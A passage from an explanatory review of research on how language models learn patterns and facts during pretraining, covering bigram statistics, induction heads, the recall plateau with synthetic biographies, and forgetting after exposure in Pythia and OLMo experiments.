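where p(z) is how often z occurs, p(k | z) is how often k really follows it, and p̂(k | z) is the model's current estimate. In the corpus about Ada and Ben there are eight different words, so an untrained model gives each a probability of 1/8. "In" makes up 3 of the 14 words, and "London" follows it two times in three, so the push from "in" to "London" is 3/14 × (2/3 − 1/8) = 0.116. From "in" to "Paris" it is only 0.045. "Was" always follows "Ada", but "Ada" occurs only once, so that push is 0.063. Here frequency outweighs certainty.

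Suppose "in" is followed by "London" in two training sentences and by "Paris" in a third. Once the model gives "London" a probability of 2/3 after "in", the average gradient on the link between the two words is zero. Each sentence still contributes a gradient, but the contributions from the London sentences and the Paris sentence cancel out. The remaining gradient comes from what the model still predicts badly, which increasingly means rarer patterns and facts.

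This also suggests why models approach longer n-grams later. An n-gram can't occur more often than the shorter n-grams inside it. In the little corpus, "in" occurs three times, "born in" twice and "Ben was born in" once. The argument doesn't depend on the design of the network, which fits Michaelov and colleagues' finding that Mamba and RWKV go through these stages in the same order as transformers.

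So far, the argument explains why rare facts are learned more slowly, but not why they would be learned in a separate, later phase. A fact that appears in the tenth batch contributes to the gradient update at the tenth step, however rare it is. For facts as a class to be learned later, the same update would have to be less effective early in training than later on. That could happen if it relies on parts of the network that haven't formed yet.

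### What the network has to build

Unigram prediction needs only one adjustable number per token, known as an output bias. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. If each score is the logarithm of the token's frequency, whatever the context, the probabilities are exactly the unigram frequencies. Models without an explicit bias can get the same effect from a constant vector in the last layer.

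For bigrams, the scores must depend on the current token. The network represents that token by an input embedding, a list of numbers, and it scores each candidate by comparing its final result with the candidate's output embedding. A single matrix between the two can store the whole bigram table. Bietti and colleagues write it as

W = Σ log p(j | i) × u(j) e(i)ᵀ

The sum runs over all pairs of tokens, e(i) is the input embedding of token i, and u(j) is the output embedding of token j. Each term responds to one input embedding and adds one output embedding, weighted by the log probability of that pair. The terms hardly interfere if the embeddings are nearly at right angles, which is true of long random lists of numbers. With 128 numbers per embedding, as in most of the paper's experiments, two random embeddings typically overlap by about 0.09, on a scale where an embedding's overlap with itself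 is 1.

Predicting from a longer context requires information from earlier positions, and in a transformer only attention moves information between positions. An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one, and takes the most information from the positions whose keys match best. Even a trigram prediction therefore needs attention to retrieve information from the previous position and another part of the model to use it.

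### Induction heads

The best-known circuit of this kind is the induction head, the subject of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022). The circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. This requires two attention heads in different layers. The first copies the identity of each token into the next position. The second attends to a position whose copied token matches the current one, and raises the probability of the token at that position.

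Olsson and colleagues illustrate the effect with the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book. Once a model has formed induction heads, it gets much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name has already appeared. It also gets worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

An induction head predicts that the current token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the context, without storing n-gram counts. This rule works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues could test for it with repeated sequences of random tokens. Although any one surname may be rare, documents often repeat names, and the gradient from every repetition pushes the model towards the same copying circuit.

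Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, just as induction heads formed. The timing could be a coincidence, especially in the large models, for which they had only 15 checkpoints. To test this, they changed the design so that a head could blend each position's key with the previous one, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump for the first time, and deeper models showed it earlier. When they removed induction heads from small trained models, those with only attention layers lost almost all of the benefit of the longer context. They did not run this removal test on their largest models,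 where the evidence is mostly correlational.

The timing differs a good deal between models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the step U at which the heads begin to form, given B sequences per batch and C tokens per sequence:

U ≈ e^13.26 / ( B^0.37 × C^0.62 )

Model size made no significant difference. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. By then, Pythia's loss on bigram text has just passed its early low and is rising.

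Whether induction heads form at all depends on the text. None formed when Aoyama and colleagues trained models on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30 per cent of the sequences contained a repeated bigram. With longer sequences, the heads formed in fewer training steps. By contrast, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) finds that in a minimal artificial task, the time they take to form grows with the square of the context length. The results probably differ because a longer stretch of real text contains more repetitions to learn from, while a longer context in an artificial task may only add places to search.

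### Why the copying circuit comes after the bigrams

Bietti and colleagues designed an experiment that requires both stored bigrams and copying. They generated sequences of characters from the bigram frequencies of Shakespeare, except that each of a few "trigger" characters had the same successor throughout a sequence, chosen afresh for every sequence. A network can store the ordinary bigrams, but it has to copy a trigger's successor from earlier in the sequence. Two-layer transformers predicted these successors with over 99 per cent accuracy when the triggers stayed the same throughout training, and with 95 per cent when they varied. One-layer transformers reached about 55 per cent.

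The networks learned the ordinary bigrams before they learned to copy. To find out why copying came later, Bietti and colleagues took a simplified network and froze some of its matrices for the first 300 steps. The matrix that turns the attended characters into a prediction could learn on its own, while attention was still spread evenly over the text. The matrices that direct attention learned nothing until that output matrix had learned. This makes sense, because attending to the right character doesn't lower the loss until the network can turn it into a prediction, so before then no gradient consistently favours attending to it.

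A model can therefore learn some patterns only after others, however common they are. Frequency also mattered, since the model took longer to learn the copying when the triggers were rare characters. Only a few characters were triggers and most of the text consisted of ordinary bigrams, so either the required order or frequency may explain why the model learned ordinary bigrams first.

A network may also use a simpler method until the circuit has formed. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports this in a two-layer transformer trained on a task that it could solve from context. Earlier in training, the first layer's heads helped reduce the loss directly. By the end, cutting their direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

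### The bigram table inside Pythia

The matrix W was constructed for a toy network. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for a counterpart in trained Pythia and GPT-2 models. They kept the trained parameters fixed and searched for a mask that sets most of them to zero. The search favoured masks that kept few parameters and made the model's predictions match actual bigram probabilities.

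About 10 million parameters were enough to closely match a bigram table, whatever the size of the model. With the best masks, the losses on individual tokens correlated with the table's at 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the complete models. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia, 0.17 per cent of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough for a correlation of 0.96. The largest share of these parameters was in the first layer's MLP, which processes each position separately. This is roughly where a direct path from the current token to the next one should be.

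A search over so many possible masks might find a bigram predictor in almost any large network. Chang and Bergen found fairly good ones even in untrained networks, particularly after inserting a trained model's embeddings. Their removal test is therefore more convincing. When they deleted the bigram subnetwork from a trained model, the model could only repeat a single common token. Deleting the same number of random parameters from each layer had almost no effect.

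They also searched for the parameters that best reproduce a model's own predictions, without reference to bigrams. When the search could keep only a few parameters, the result resembled a bigram table more than the original model. Bigrams therefore appear to be the best use of limited capacity, which is consistent with the frequency argument.

In the one-billion-parameter Pythia, the subnetwork matched the bigram table best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the whole model's predictions had been closest to bigrams. The model was still improving its bigram table while its predictions moved away from it. The table also survives to the end of training, in a less compact form. Half a million parameters achieve a correlation of 0.95 at step 4,000 and 0.92 at step 143,000. The model thus continues to learn bigrams after the early "bigram phase", which is the period when little else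 shapes its predictions.

### Predicting when a model will learn a fact

If frequent and simple patterns come first, counts from the training text should say something about when a model will learn a given fact. Picozzi tested this on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The basic measure is a margin, the log probability of the right answer minus that of one particular wrong answer. One can compute it from a model's predictions or from n-gram counts. For "Ben was born in", with "Paris" as the right answer and "London" as the wrong one, the small corpus gives these margins:

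- Unigram: ln(1/14) − ln(2/14) = −0.69
- Bigram: ln(1/3) − ln(2/3) = −0.69
- Trigram: ln(1/2) − ln(1/2) = 0

Picozzi computed unigram, bigram and trigram margins before looking at any model's behaviour. For each model size, he fitted a formula that combines the three into a predicted margin at every checkpoint. In the two smaller models, the weight moved from unigrams towards bigrams and trigrams as training went on. He then applied the formula unchanged to 180 new facts for the two smaller models and 300 for the largest.

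Trajectory R² is the share of the variation in the models' margins, across facts and checkpoints, that the formula accounts for. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean the formula does no better than always predicting the average margin. The second measure is the error in predicting when a model acquires a fact. Picozzi counts a fact as acquired at the first checkpoint after which the margin stays above a fixed threshold, and measures errors in doublings of the step number. The table converts these into ratios, so a twofold error would mean predicting step 2,000 for a fact the model acquires at step 1,000 or 4,000.

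| Pythia model | Trajectory R² | Typical timing error, n-gram formula | Typical timing error, same date for every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.79 | 1.7-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 160 million | 0.79 | 1.9-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 410 million | 0.78 | 1.9-fold | 2.0-fold |

An R² of about 0.78 is high for a prediction from such crude counts, but the timing results are uneven. In the largest model, the formula hardly did better than guessing the same acquisition date for every fact. R² can still be high because it also reflects how well the formula predicts which facts end up with large margins. The criterion for "acquired" is also weak. A model can meet it by preferring "Paris" to "London" while giving both a tiny probability, and it may still fail to answer when the question is reworded.

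These results are also observational, as Picozzi points out, so facts with favourable counts may be easier to learn for other reasons. He therefore ran a randomised experiment in an artificial language. He varied evidence depth, the simplest level of statistic that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. Statistics below the chosen depth favoured neither answer, and those at or above it fully determined the right one. Ben's birthplace would be a deep fact in this sense because only the 5-gram identifies the right city, although in his case the unigrams and bigrams favour the wrong city instead of neither.

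Picozzi rotated the same facts through five depths in runs that shared their starting parameters and batch order. Models took about 4.3 times as long to acquire the first 10 to 20 per cent of the facts at the greatest depth as at the smallest, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 3.5 to 5.3. The margins began to move equally early at all depths, but a lasting preference for the right answer came later at the greatest depth than at the smallest.

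A second experiment used small models built like GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and held the number of exposures fixed. In one language, the deep facts required the model to copy from a distant point in the text. In the other, the answer depended on whether an odd or even number of four cues had a certain value, so knowing only three of them did not help. Depth delayed learning by a factor of 1.75 to 2.86 across all six combinations of model and language. Complexity therefore causes a delay even when frequency is equal, an effect that Bietti and colleagues could not separate from that of rarity.

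### Facts as rare n-grams

Whether something is a pattern or a fact in the everyday sense doesn't determine how often it appears in text or how many layers a model needs to predict it. The copying rule of induction heads needs two layers, yet models learn it early because repetition is so common in text. Predicting the second word of "Burkina Faso" takes only a bigram, but a model may still learn it late if few training texts mention the country. Nguyen's bigram-only model similarly did poorly on rare tokens.

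Learning some facts may therefore just be learning rare n-grams. Picozzi's results suggest this is true of facts whose answers the local wording already favours. Michaelov and colleagues also cite some evidence from inside the networks. Work on Meta's OPT models found neurons apparently dedicated to a few specific n-grams, with more such neurons in the larger models. For facts of this kind, learning patterns before facts just means learning common n-grams before rare ones.

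This idea doesn't apply to every fact. A trigram includes only the two words before the answer, so if the subject appears earlier, the trigram margin reflects only which answer is more common after those two words, whatever the subject. A longer n-gram can include the subject, but it matches only one wording, like the 5-gram about Ben. To recall the fact in other wordings, the model needs a separate circuit that links the subject to the object regardless of the words between them.

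## The plateau before a model can recall facts about individuals

While a model is still building such a circuit, it can train on a fact many times without getting noticeably better at recalling it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured this delay in *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?* by training small transformers on short biographies of invented people. The models quickly learned general statistics, such as which cities people come from. Their performance then plateaued for a long stretch before they began to learn which city each person came from.

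### Separating knowledge of people from general statistics

The biographies follow a method from *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people. A program gives each person a unique name and randomly picks a birth date, birthplace, university and so on. It then inserts these into sentence templates such as "[name] was born in [city]". Zucchet and colleagues reserved some templates for testing, so a model could not do well just by reciting training sentences.

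Most of the words in a biography belong to the templates, and a model can predict them without knowing anything about the person. Zucchet and colleagues therefore looked at the loss on the attribute values alone. Since the program picks the values at random, a name contains no clue to the person's birthplace. A model that knows only how common each value is can at best reach an average loss of

baseline = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

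where the sum runs over the possible values v, and p(v) is the share of people who have that value. This quantity is the entropy of the attribute. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), which uses the same kind of biographies, gives 7.64 bits for 200 equally likely cities, or 5.30 nats. The table shows what the loss would be at different stages of learning if every city were a single token.

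| What the model knows | Average loss on the city | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (50,000 tokens equally likely) | 10.82 | about 0% |
| One of 200 cities comes next | 5.30 | 0.5% |
| The same, plus the birthplaces of one person in ten | 4.77 | about 10% |
| Everyone's birthplace | 0 | 100% |

More than half of the possible fall in loss occurs before the model can recall anyone's birthplace. The baseline is even lower when some values are more common than others. If half of all the people came from one city and the rest were spread evenly over the other 199, the baseline would be 3.34, and a model that always named that city would be right half the time. This happens to some extent in the data of Allen-Zhu and Li, where so many employers are based in New York that always guessing it as the work city scores well. Accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline.

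In the first phase that Zucchet and colleagues describe, the loss on attribute values falls quickly to about this baseline. The model needs little more than n-grams to get this far, because the last few words of the template show that a city comes next. The loss then plateaus near the baseline. In the third phase it drops below the baseline, which is only possible if the model has learned something about individuals.

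The length of the plateau grows almost in proportion to the number of people to learn about. At a fixed batch size, doubling the number of people also doubles the number of steps between two biographies of the same person, so the number of exposures per person by the end of the plateau should be roughly constant. A plateau that takes twice as many steps therefore doesn't mean that each fact is twice as hard to learn.

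### What forms during the plateau

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to the time the model needs to form the attention circuit for recall. Earlier research on trained models suggests how this circuit works. For the prompt "Marta Lind was born in", attention heads in the early layers first combine "Marta" and "Lind" at the last token of the name, since many people may share either part. Feed-forward layers (MLPs) then retrieve what the model has stored about this combination. Attention heads in later layers carry the relevant information from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the city.

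The feed-forward lookup works much like the bigram matrix of Bietti and colleagues, except that it maps a whole name to a birthplace rather than the current token to the next one.

Each of these parts is of little use without the other. If attention is spread evenly over 50 earlier tokens, a two-token name makes up 4 per cent of the information that reaches the end of the prompt, so the model can hardly learn to connect it with a city. But as with the copying circuit, the model gains little from attending to the name until it has stored something about the person. Both parts therefore improve slowly at first, and the loss barely changes.

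To test whether attention delays recall, Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model and saved its checkpoints. They then trained new models from scratch, replacing their attention patterns with those of the reference model at a chosen checkpoint. These patterns determine how much each position draws on every earlier one. The new models still had to learn everything else, including the facts. Patterns from later checkpoints shortened the plateau, and patterns from after the reference model's plateau largely removed it from the new models. This is much stronger evidence than the two events coinciding, because the experiment changed the attention patterns but not the biographies.

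Another explanation for the plateau is that templates occur far more often than facts about any one person. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, found the plateau when they trained the 160-million-parameter Pythia architecture on biographies of 100,000 people. They used 100 templates for each attribute, so if every person has one biography, each template occurs about 1,000 times for every statement of one person's birthplace. Wang and colleagues argue that the model first learns what each template implies and then relies on that almost entirely, while its knowledge of names has hardly started to develop.

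To check this, Wang and colleagues compared the answers of a checkpoint from the plateau with those of a fully trained one. The plateau checkpoint's answers to the same template varied less from person to person, as expected if the model mostly ignores the name. Their mathematical argument concerns a simplified one-layer network, so it may not describe Pythia exactly. It is compatible with the attention experiment, since frequent templates could explain why attention first settles on the wrong words, and this misdirected attention could then explain why the model learns facts about people only later.

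Feed-forward layers are probably where models usually store such facts, but a model can learn them without these layers. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained an eight-layer transformer without feed-forward layers until it recalled every fact about 4,000 people. Attention heads can also store associations, in the matrices that determine what each head adds to the position it writes to.

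### Famous people shorten the wait

A model uses the same circuit to recall facts about every person, so it can build the circuit from biographies of only some of them. Zucchet and colleagues made some people appear much more often than others, with frequencies that followed a power law, and found that this shortened the plateau.

Suppose there are 10,000 people and the k-th most common appears with frequency proportional to 1/k. The most common person then accounts for about 10 per cent of all biographies, and the top 100 account for 53 per cent. Early in training, this is almost like having a population of a few hundred, and the plateau is short for small populations. However, the rarest person appears only about a tenth as often as they would if everyone were equally common. A model trained this way starts learning about individuals sooner but may take longer to learn about all of them.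 Zucchet and colleagues accordingly found that the best degree of unevenness depends on the number of people and the length of training.

Changing the training schedule can avoid some of this delay. One tested schedule starts with a small group of people and switches to the whole population after the circuit has had time to form. Models trained this way could recall more facts at the end than models trained for the same number of steps on everyone equally from the start. The order of the training text can thus affect how much a model learns, even though the facts themselves stay the same.

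Allen-Zhu and Li found a related benefit from adding "celebrities", people with many differently worded biographies, to the training data. Models trained this way were considerably better at answering questions about other people, who had only one biography each. A model's ability to recall a fact about Marta Lind may therefore depend partly on texts that never mention her. An attribution method that searches only for texts containing the fact will miss that contribution.

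### Why one wording is not enough

By the end of the plateau, a model can connect some people with their attributes in text that resembles its training data, but it may still fail to answer questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million parameters for 540 passes on one biography per person, with the six sentences always in the same order. The model predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99 per cent accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, so that it could learn the format, and asked it about the other half. It answered 9.7 per cent of these questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, still had this problem after fine-tuning.

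Varying the biographies made an enormous difference:

| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers about people not used in fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five wordings, with the sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

Shuffling has to produce several versions to help. With a single shuffled biography per person, accuracy was only 4.4 per cent.

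The model trained on one biography per person had learned the wrong associations. Its one fairly good result was for birth dates, at 33 per cent, and the birth date was always the first attribute after the name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to identify the attributes from the model's internal state at each point in a biography. Just after the name, a classifier could identify the employer only 2 per cent of the time. It succeeded only immediately before the employer, after the model had processed the birth date, birthplace, university and subject. The model seems to have learned something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta", which doesn't help when a question gives only a name. When the model was trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could identify nearly all six attributes straight after the name.

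This resembles the difference between a long n-gram and a fact. A model trained on the same sentences, always in the same order, can predict the employer from any of the preceding words. Shuffling makes most of those words unreliable, and the name is the only clue present every time.

Wang and colleagues obtained a similar result without using questions. After training on one biography per person, their Pythia model predicted the first token of an attribute correctly 96 per cent of the time in the training biographies, but only 15 per cent in newly worded ones. With five biographies per person, it reached 95 per cent in newly worded ones. The plateau appeared in both cases. Its end therefore shows that the model has started to learn about individuals, but only a test with new wording can show whether it can recall the facts.

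Questions in the training data can make up for a lack of variety. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the others, even though it had seen only one biography of each person. It learned first from the questions and only later connected this knowledge with the biographies. Real web text contains plenty of questions and answers, so a model trained on it would probably do better with a fact seen in only one form than the 9.7 per cent figure suggests.

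### How many contexts a fact needs

More variety also has a drawback, which Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) measured in *Facts in Stats* using a much simpler artificial language. Each fact is a source token and a target token placed in a sequence of 50 tokens. The other tokens are meaningless filler that follows bigram probabilities. There are 100 facts and ten templates, which can differ in the filler's bigram probabilities, the positions of the two fact tokens, or both. Behnia and colleagues varied how many templates each fact appeared in during training, from one to nine. Facts and templates occurred about equally often in every condition, so only the number of fact-template combinations changed.

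The models always learned to complete facts in the templates they had seen them in, but took longer when there were more of these templates. When the position of the fact tokens differed between templates, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates mostly failed on new combinations of fact and template, however long they trained. Low template variety caused only a slight delay when the position was fixed, because the model could use the position to find the fact.

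The best amount of variety also depended on the length of training. After 3,000 steps, models with an intermediate amount did best. By 16,000 steps, those with the most variety had caught up, while most of those with the least still failed. Paraphrases could therefore appear to hinder the learning of facts in a short experiment but help in a longer one with the same data.

Behnia and colleagues also found that models learned where a fact belongs before learning which fact belongs there. This matches the first two phases in the biographies, where models can predict that a city comes next long before they can predict which one. Making the filler harder to predict, by using trigram instead of bigram statistics or more kinds of filler token, could also delay the learning of facts. Adding more facts slowed the learning of the filler statistics, though by less. Pattern learning and fact learning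 therefore overlap and affect each other, even in a setting designed to keep them apart.

Attention is also only part of the explanation in these experiments. When Behnia and colleagues gave a model trained with low variety the attention patterns of a well-trained one, it learned the positions and the filler statistics but still failed to recall facts in new contexts. It recalled them much better when it also received the well-trained model's output embeddings. Zucchet and colleagues shortened the plateau by transplanting attention patterns, but their models already had varied wording to learn from. Good attention patterns may speed up learning when the wording is varied without being enough to make up for a lack of variety.

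### Confident guesses about strangers

A model on the plateau is appropriately uncertain about people who were not in its training data. It gives each of 200 cities a probability of about 0.005 of being such a person's birthplace. Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as the model starts to learn about individuals, it also gives confident answers about people it has never trained on. These answers are nearly always wrong, because a new name contains no information about the right one.

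As the loss on known people falls, the loss on unseen people rises, because the model makes confident predictions about them too. If it gives one city a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 199, its average loss on unseen people is about 7.56, compared with 5.30 for a model that gives all 200 cities equal probability. This overconfidence probably arises because the recall circuit responds to any name. A new name partly matches stored names, and the circuit returns whatever is associated with them. These confident errors, often called hallucinations, therefore appear when the model first learns real facts about individuals, even if its training data contains no false statements.

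### New people and old facts

Training a model further on new people damages its recall of the old ones. Zucchet and colleagues saw recall of the original people fall sharply at the start of such training, and mixing some of the old biographies back in restored part of it. Wang and colleagues measured the loss in a larger population, where their Pythia model recalled about 95 per cent of the first tokens for 100,000 people. After further training on 20,000 new people alone, it recalled 94 per cent for the new people and 9 per cent for the original ones. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, recall of the original people fell to 25 per cent after training on new people alone, but stayed at 94 per cent when old biographies made up a tenth of the text.

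Some of these facts may still be in the model. Palit and colleagues split the possible values of each attribute in half and trained a model on two groups of 2,000 people, with each group's values drawn from a different half. They then trained it on 500 new people, whose values all came from the second half. Recall of the first group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, although no text about the first group had reappeared, and then slowly declined. When the new people's values came from both halves, recall of both groups simply declined slowly.

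The old facts come back without further exposure, so they cannot have been erased. Palit and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift that affects all the old facts at once. The model represents questions about hometowns in much the same way regardless of the person, and the first thing it learns from the new biographies is which set of towns the answers now come from. This pushes its internal state in the same direction for everyone. The model keeps the overall size of this state fixed, so a large common shift leaves less room for the part that identifies the person. Once the model has to tell the new people apart, training partly undoes the shift. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

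OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, showed the same collapse and recovery when it was taught about invented people. The old facts were real ones that the model already knew, such as the locations of company headquarters. But when the new facts were about real products and their makers, the old facts did not recover. The kind of product gives a hint about the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift remained useful and training never reversed it. Removing a single direction from each weight update brought most of the old facts back in this case too. A drop in accuracy between two checkpoints can therefore mean that a fact has become temporarily inaccessible, and accuracy can rise later without the model seeing the fact again.

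### From biographies to web text

The results on real products are a reason for caution about generalising from invented people. In these biographies, a person's name is unrelated to their attributes, and the few attributes have well-defined lists of possible values. In real text, someone with the surname Chen is more likely than average to have been born in China, so a model can improve on the overall distribution without knowing anything about the individual. The nearby words also make some answers more likely, as with the facts whose learning Picozzi predicted from n-gram counts. The clean baseline of 5.30 would therefore become a gradual slope, and the plateau would be harder to see.

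The number of exposures is also very different. The model in the main experiment of Palit and colleagues trained for 16,000 steps on batches of 256 biographies, or about 1,000 biographies for each of the 4,000 people. Many facts on the web appear in only a few documents. Experiments that insert invented facts into ordinary pretraining are a better guide to what a model can learn from so few exposures.

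On the other hand, web text already has the uneven frequencies that shorten the plateau. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) models how often concepts occur in natural language as a power law with an exponent above 1, which is steeper than the 1/k example above. A model trained on such text could form its recall circuits by learning about a few frequently mentioned people and places. It could then learn rare facts that appear later without another plateau, because the circuits would already exist. If so, the plateau is mainly a stage in the model's development, and how long it delays the learning of a fact depends on when in training the fact appears.

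This remains a conjecture for large models. Wang and colleagues report a plateau when training the Pythia architecture on biographies, which doesn't show that the released Pythia models had one when trained on the Pile. Behnia and colleagues leave noisy, long-tailed data to future work. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), a study of low-precision training, comes closer to realistic conditions by inserting biographies of 20,000 invented people into educational web pages. It measures the model's general loss and its recall of these people separately, and finds that storing numbers with only four bits slows the learning of rare facts in a way that the loss curve misses. However, its recall test prompts the model with the beginning of a sentence template from training, so a model could pass without being able to answer the same question in other words.

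## What a single exposure to a fact changes, and how fast it fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied what a model gains from reading a fact once or a few times in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (a different group from Chang, Tu and Bergen, who studied learning curves). The researchers had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopaedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They added these passages to the ordinary training text of OLMo, an open language model, and tested the model after every training step. They used versions with one and seven billion parameters, and resumed training from checkpoints that had read about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Each batch had 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 4.2 million tokens, and a passage took up part of one sequence.

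The passages were split into three groups of 40:

- Once: the model read the passage a single time, at the start.
- Duplicate: the model read the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart.
- Paraphrase: the model read ten differently worded versions, also 100 steps apart.

After these 1,000 steps, training went on for another 1,500 without the passages.

Each passage came with 15 test sentences, or probes, each scored by the log probability the model assigned to its final phrase. Five memorisation probes copied sentences from the passage. In one, Mars "underwent significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership", and the scored phrase was "Zorgon's leadership". Five semantic probes reworded the copied sentences but kept their endings. Five compositional probes required the model to combine several sentences of the passage. The semantic probes come closest to testing fact recall, though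 they test only whether the right ending became more probable, not whether the model would produce it.

### Measuring the jump and what remains of it

A batch continues to affect the model for some time after the step in which it appears, because the optimiser works with a running average of recent gradients. In OLMo's training, this average keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each step, so a batch's share of it shrinks to 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent, after 50 steps. Chang and colleagues therefore look for the highest log probability within 50 steps of an exposure and treat that as the peak. Writing ℓ for the log probability of the probe's ending, they define two quantities:

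effectivity of exposure i = ℓ(peak after exposure i) − ℓ(just before exposure i)

retainability after t steps = [ ℓ(t steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure) ] / [ ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure) ]

Suppose a model gives the right ending a probability of 0.0010 before its only exposure to a fact, 0.0016 at the peak and 0.0012 later. The effectivity is ln 1.6, or 0.47 nats. The remaining gain is ln 1.2, or 0.18 nats, so retainability has fallen to 0.39.

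In all three conditions, the log probability jumped soon after an exposure and then declined. The jump was largest for memorisation probes, smaller for semantic ones and smallest for compositional ones. The first exposure had the largest effect, and later exposures had roughly equal effects.

The jump from a single exposure was no larger at 1.5 trillion tokens than at 170 billion. The late checkpoint had a lower learning rate (0.00010 for the larger model, compared with 0.00028 early on), which might have hidden an improvement. But when Chang and colleagues trained all three checkpoints at the same constant rate, the later ones still did not learn more from an exposure. The jumps were, however, larger in the seven-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. Chang and colleagues suggest that training on more text helps mainly because it exposes the model to more facts more often, not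 because the model gets better at learning from each sentence.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, continued training OLMo checkpoints on biomedical abstracts and inserted the same invented passages ten times each. Checkpoints from later in pretraining gained less on the probes and lost more of their performance on other tasks. Kim and colleagues link this to the feed-forward layers, which combine a large set of stored vectors. As pretraining goes on, a model relies on fewer of these vectors, so new facts may keep overwriting the same ones. Boosting little-used vectors in the final model improved both learning and retention, though not to the level of the earlier checkpoints.

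The two findings may be compatible. Effectivity measures the immediate jump, while Kim and colleagues measured the gain left at the end of training, after any forgetting between exposures. They also switched the model to a new kind of text. Their main experiment used a learning rate of 0.0004, about four times the rate at which Chang and colleagues resumed training the late seven-billion-parameter checkpoint. A late checkpoint may get the same jump from a fact but keep less of it under these conditions.

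We can infer little from either result about the first steps of training. The earliest checkpoint of the large model used by Chang and colleagues had been trained on 177 billion tokens, more than half of what Pythia is trained on in total, and was long past the stage at which models resemble bigram tables. But at the earliest checkpoint of the one-billion-parameter model, log probabilities fluctuated so much that no forgetting curve fitted most of the probe types. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may need some pretraining before it can learn facts stably, and that smaller models may need more.

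### A worked example of forgetting

After the last exposure, retainability falls in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log( t₂ / t₁ )

The decay constant a measures how fast the gain disappears. The model loses the same share of the original gain each time the number of steps doubles. Chang and colleagues call this relationship a power law, but a power law is a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic.

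They write "log" without giving a base, but it must be 10. For duplicated passages at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, they estimate that the gain on memorisation probes will reach zero when the log of the number of further tokens is 11.02. If this were a natural logarithm, it would mean 61,000 tokens, which is under 2 per cent of a single batch. In base 10, it means 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps. The decay constant of 0.25 fits this too. A line that falls by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in steps and reaches zero at step 25,000 starts at about 1.1 at step 1, close to the 1 it should have by definition. With natural logarithms it would start at 2.5. The formula for this case is therefore

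R(t) ≈ 0.25 × log₁₀( 25,000 / t )

Suppose that ten exposures have raised the probability of the right ending from 0.001 to 0.020, a gain of 3 nats.

| Steps since the peak | Share of the gain left | Probability of the right ending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.020 |
| 10 | 85% | 0.013 |
| 100 | 60% | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 35% | 0.0029 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.0013 |
| 25,000 | 0% | 0.0010 |

The model loses as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The last two rows are extrapolations, because the experiment measured forgetting for only about 1,500 steps.

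The next table gives the decay constants for duplicated passages in the seven-billion-parameter model, first with OLMo's falling learning rate and then with a constant one.

| Probe | Learning rate | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion | 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | OLMo's own | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Memorisation | constant | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Semantic | OLMo's own | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
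| Semantic | constant | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Compositional | OLMo's own | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
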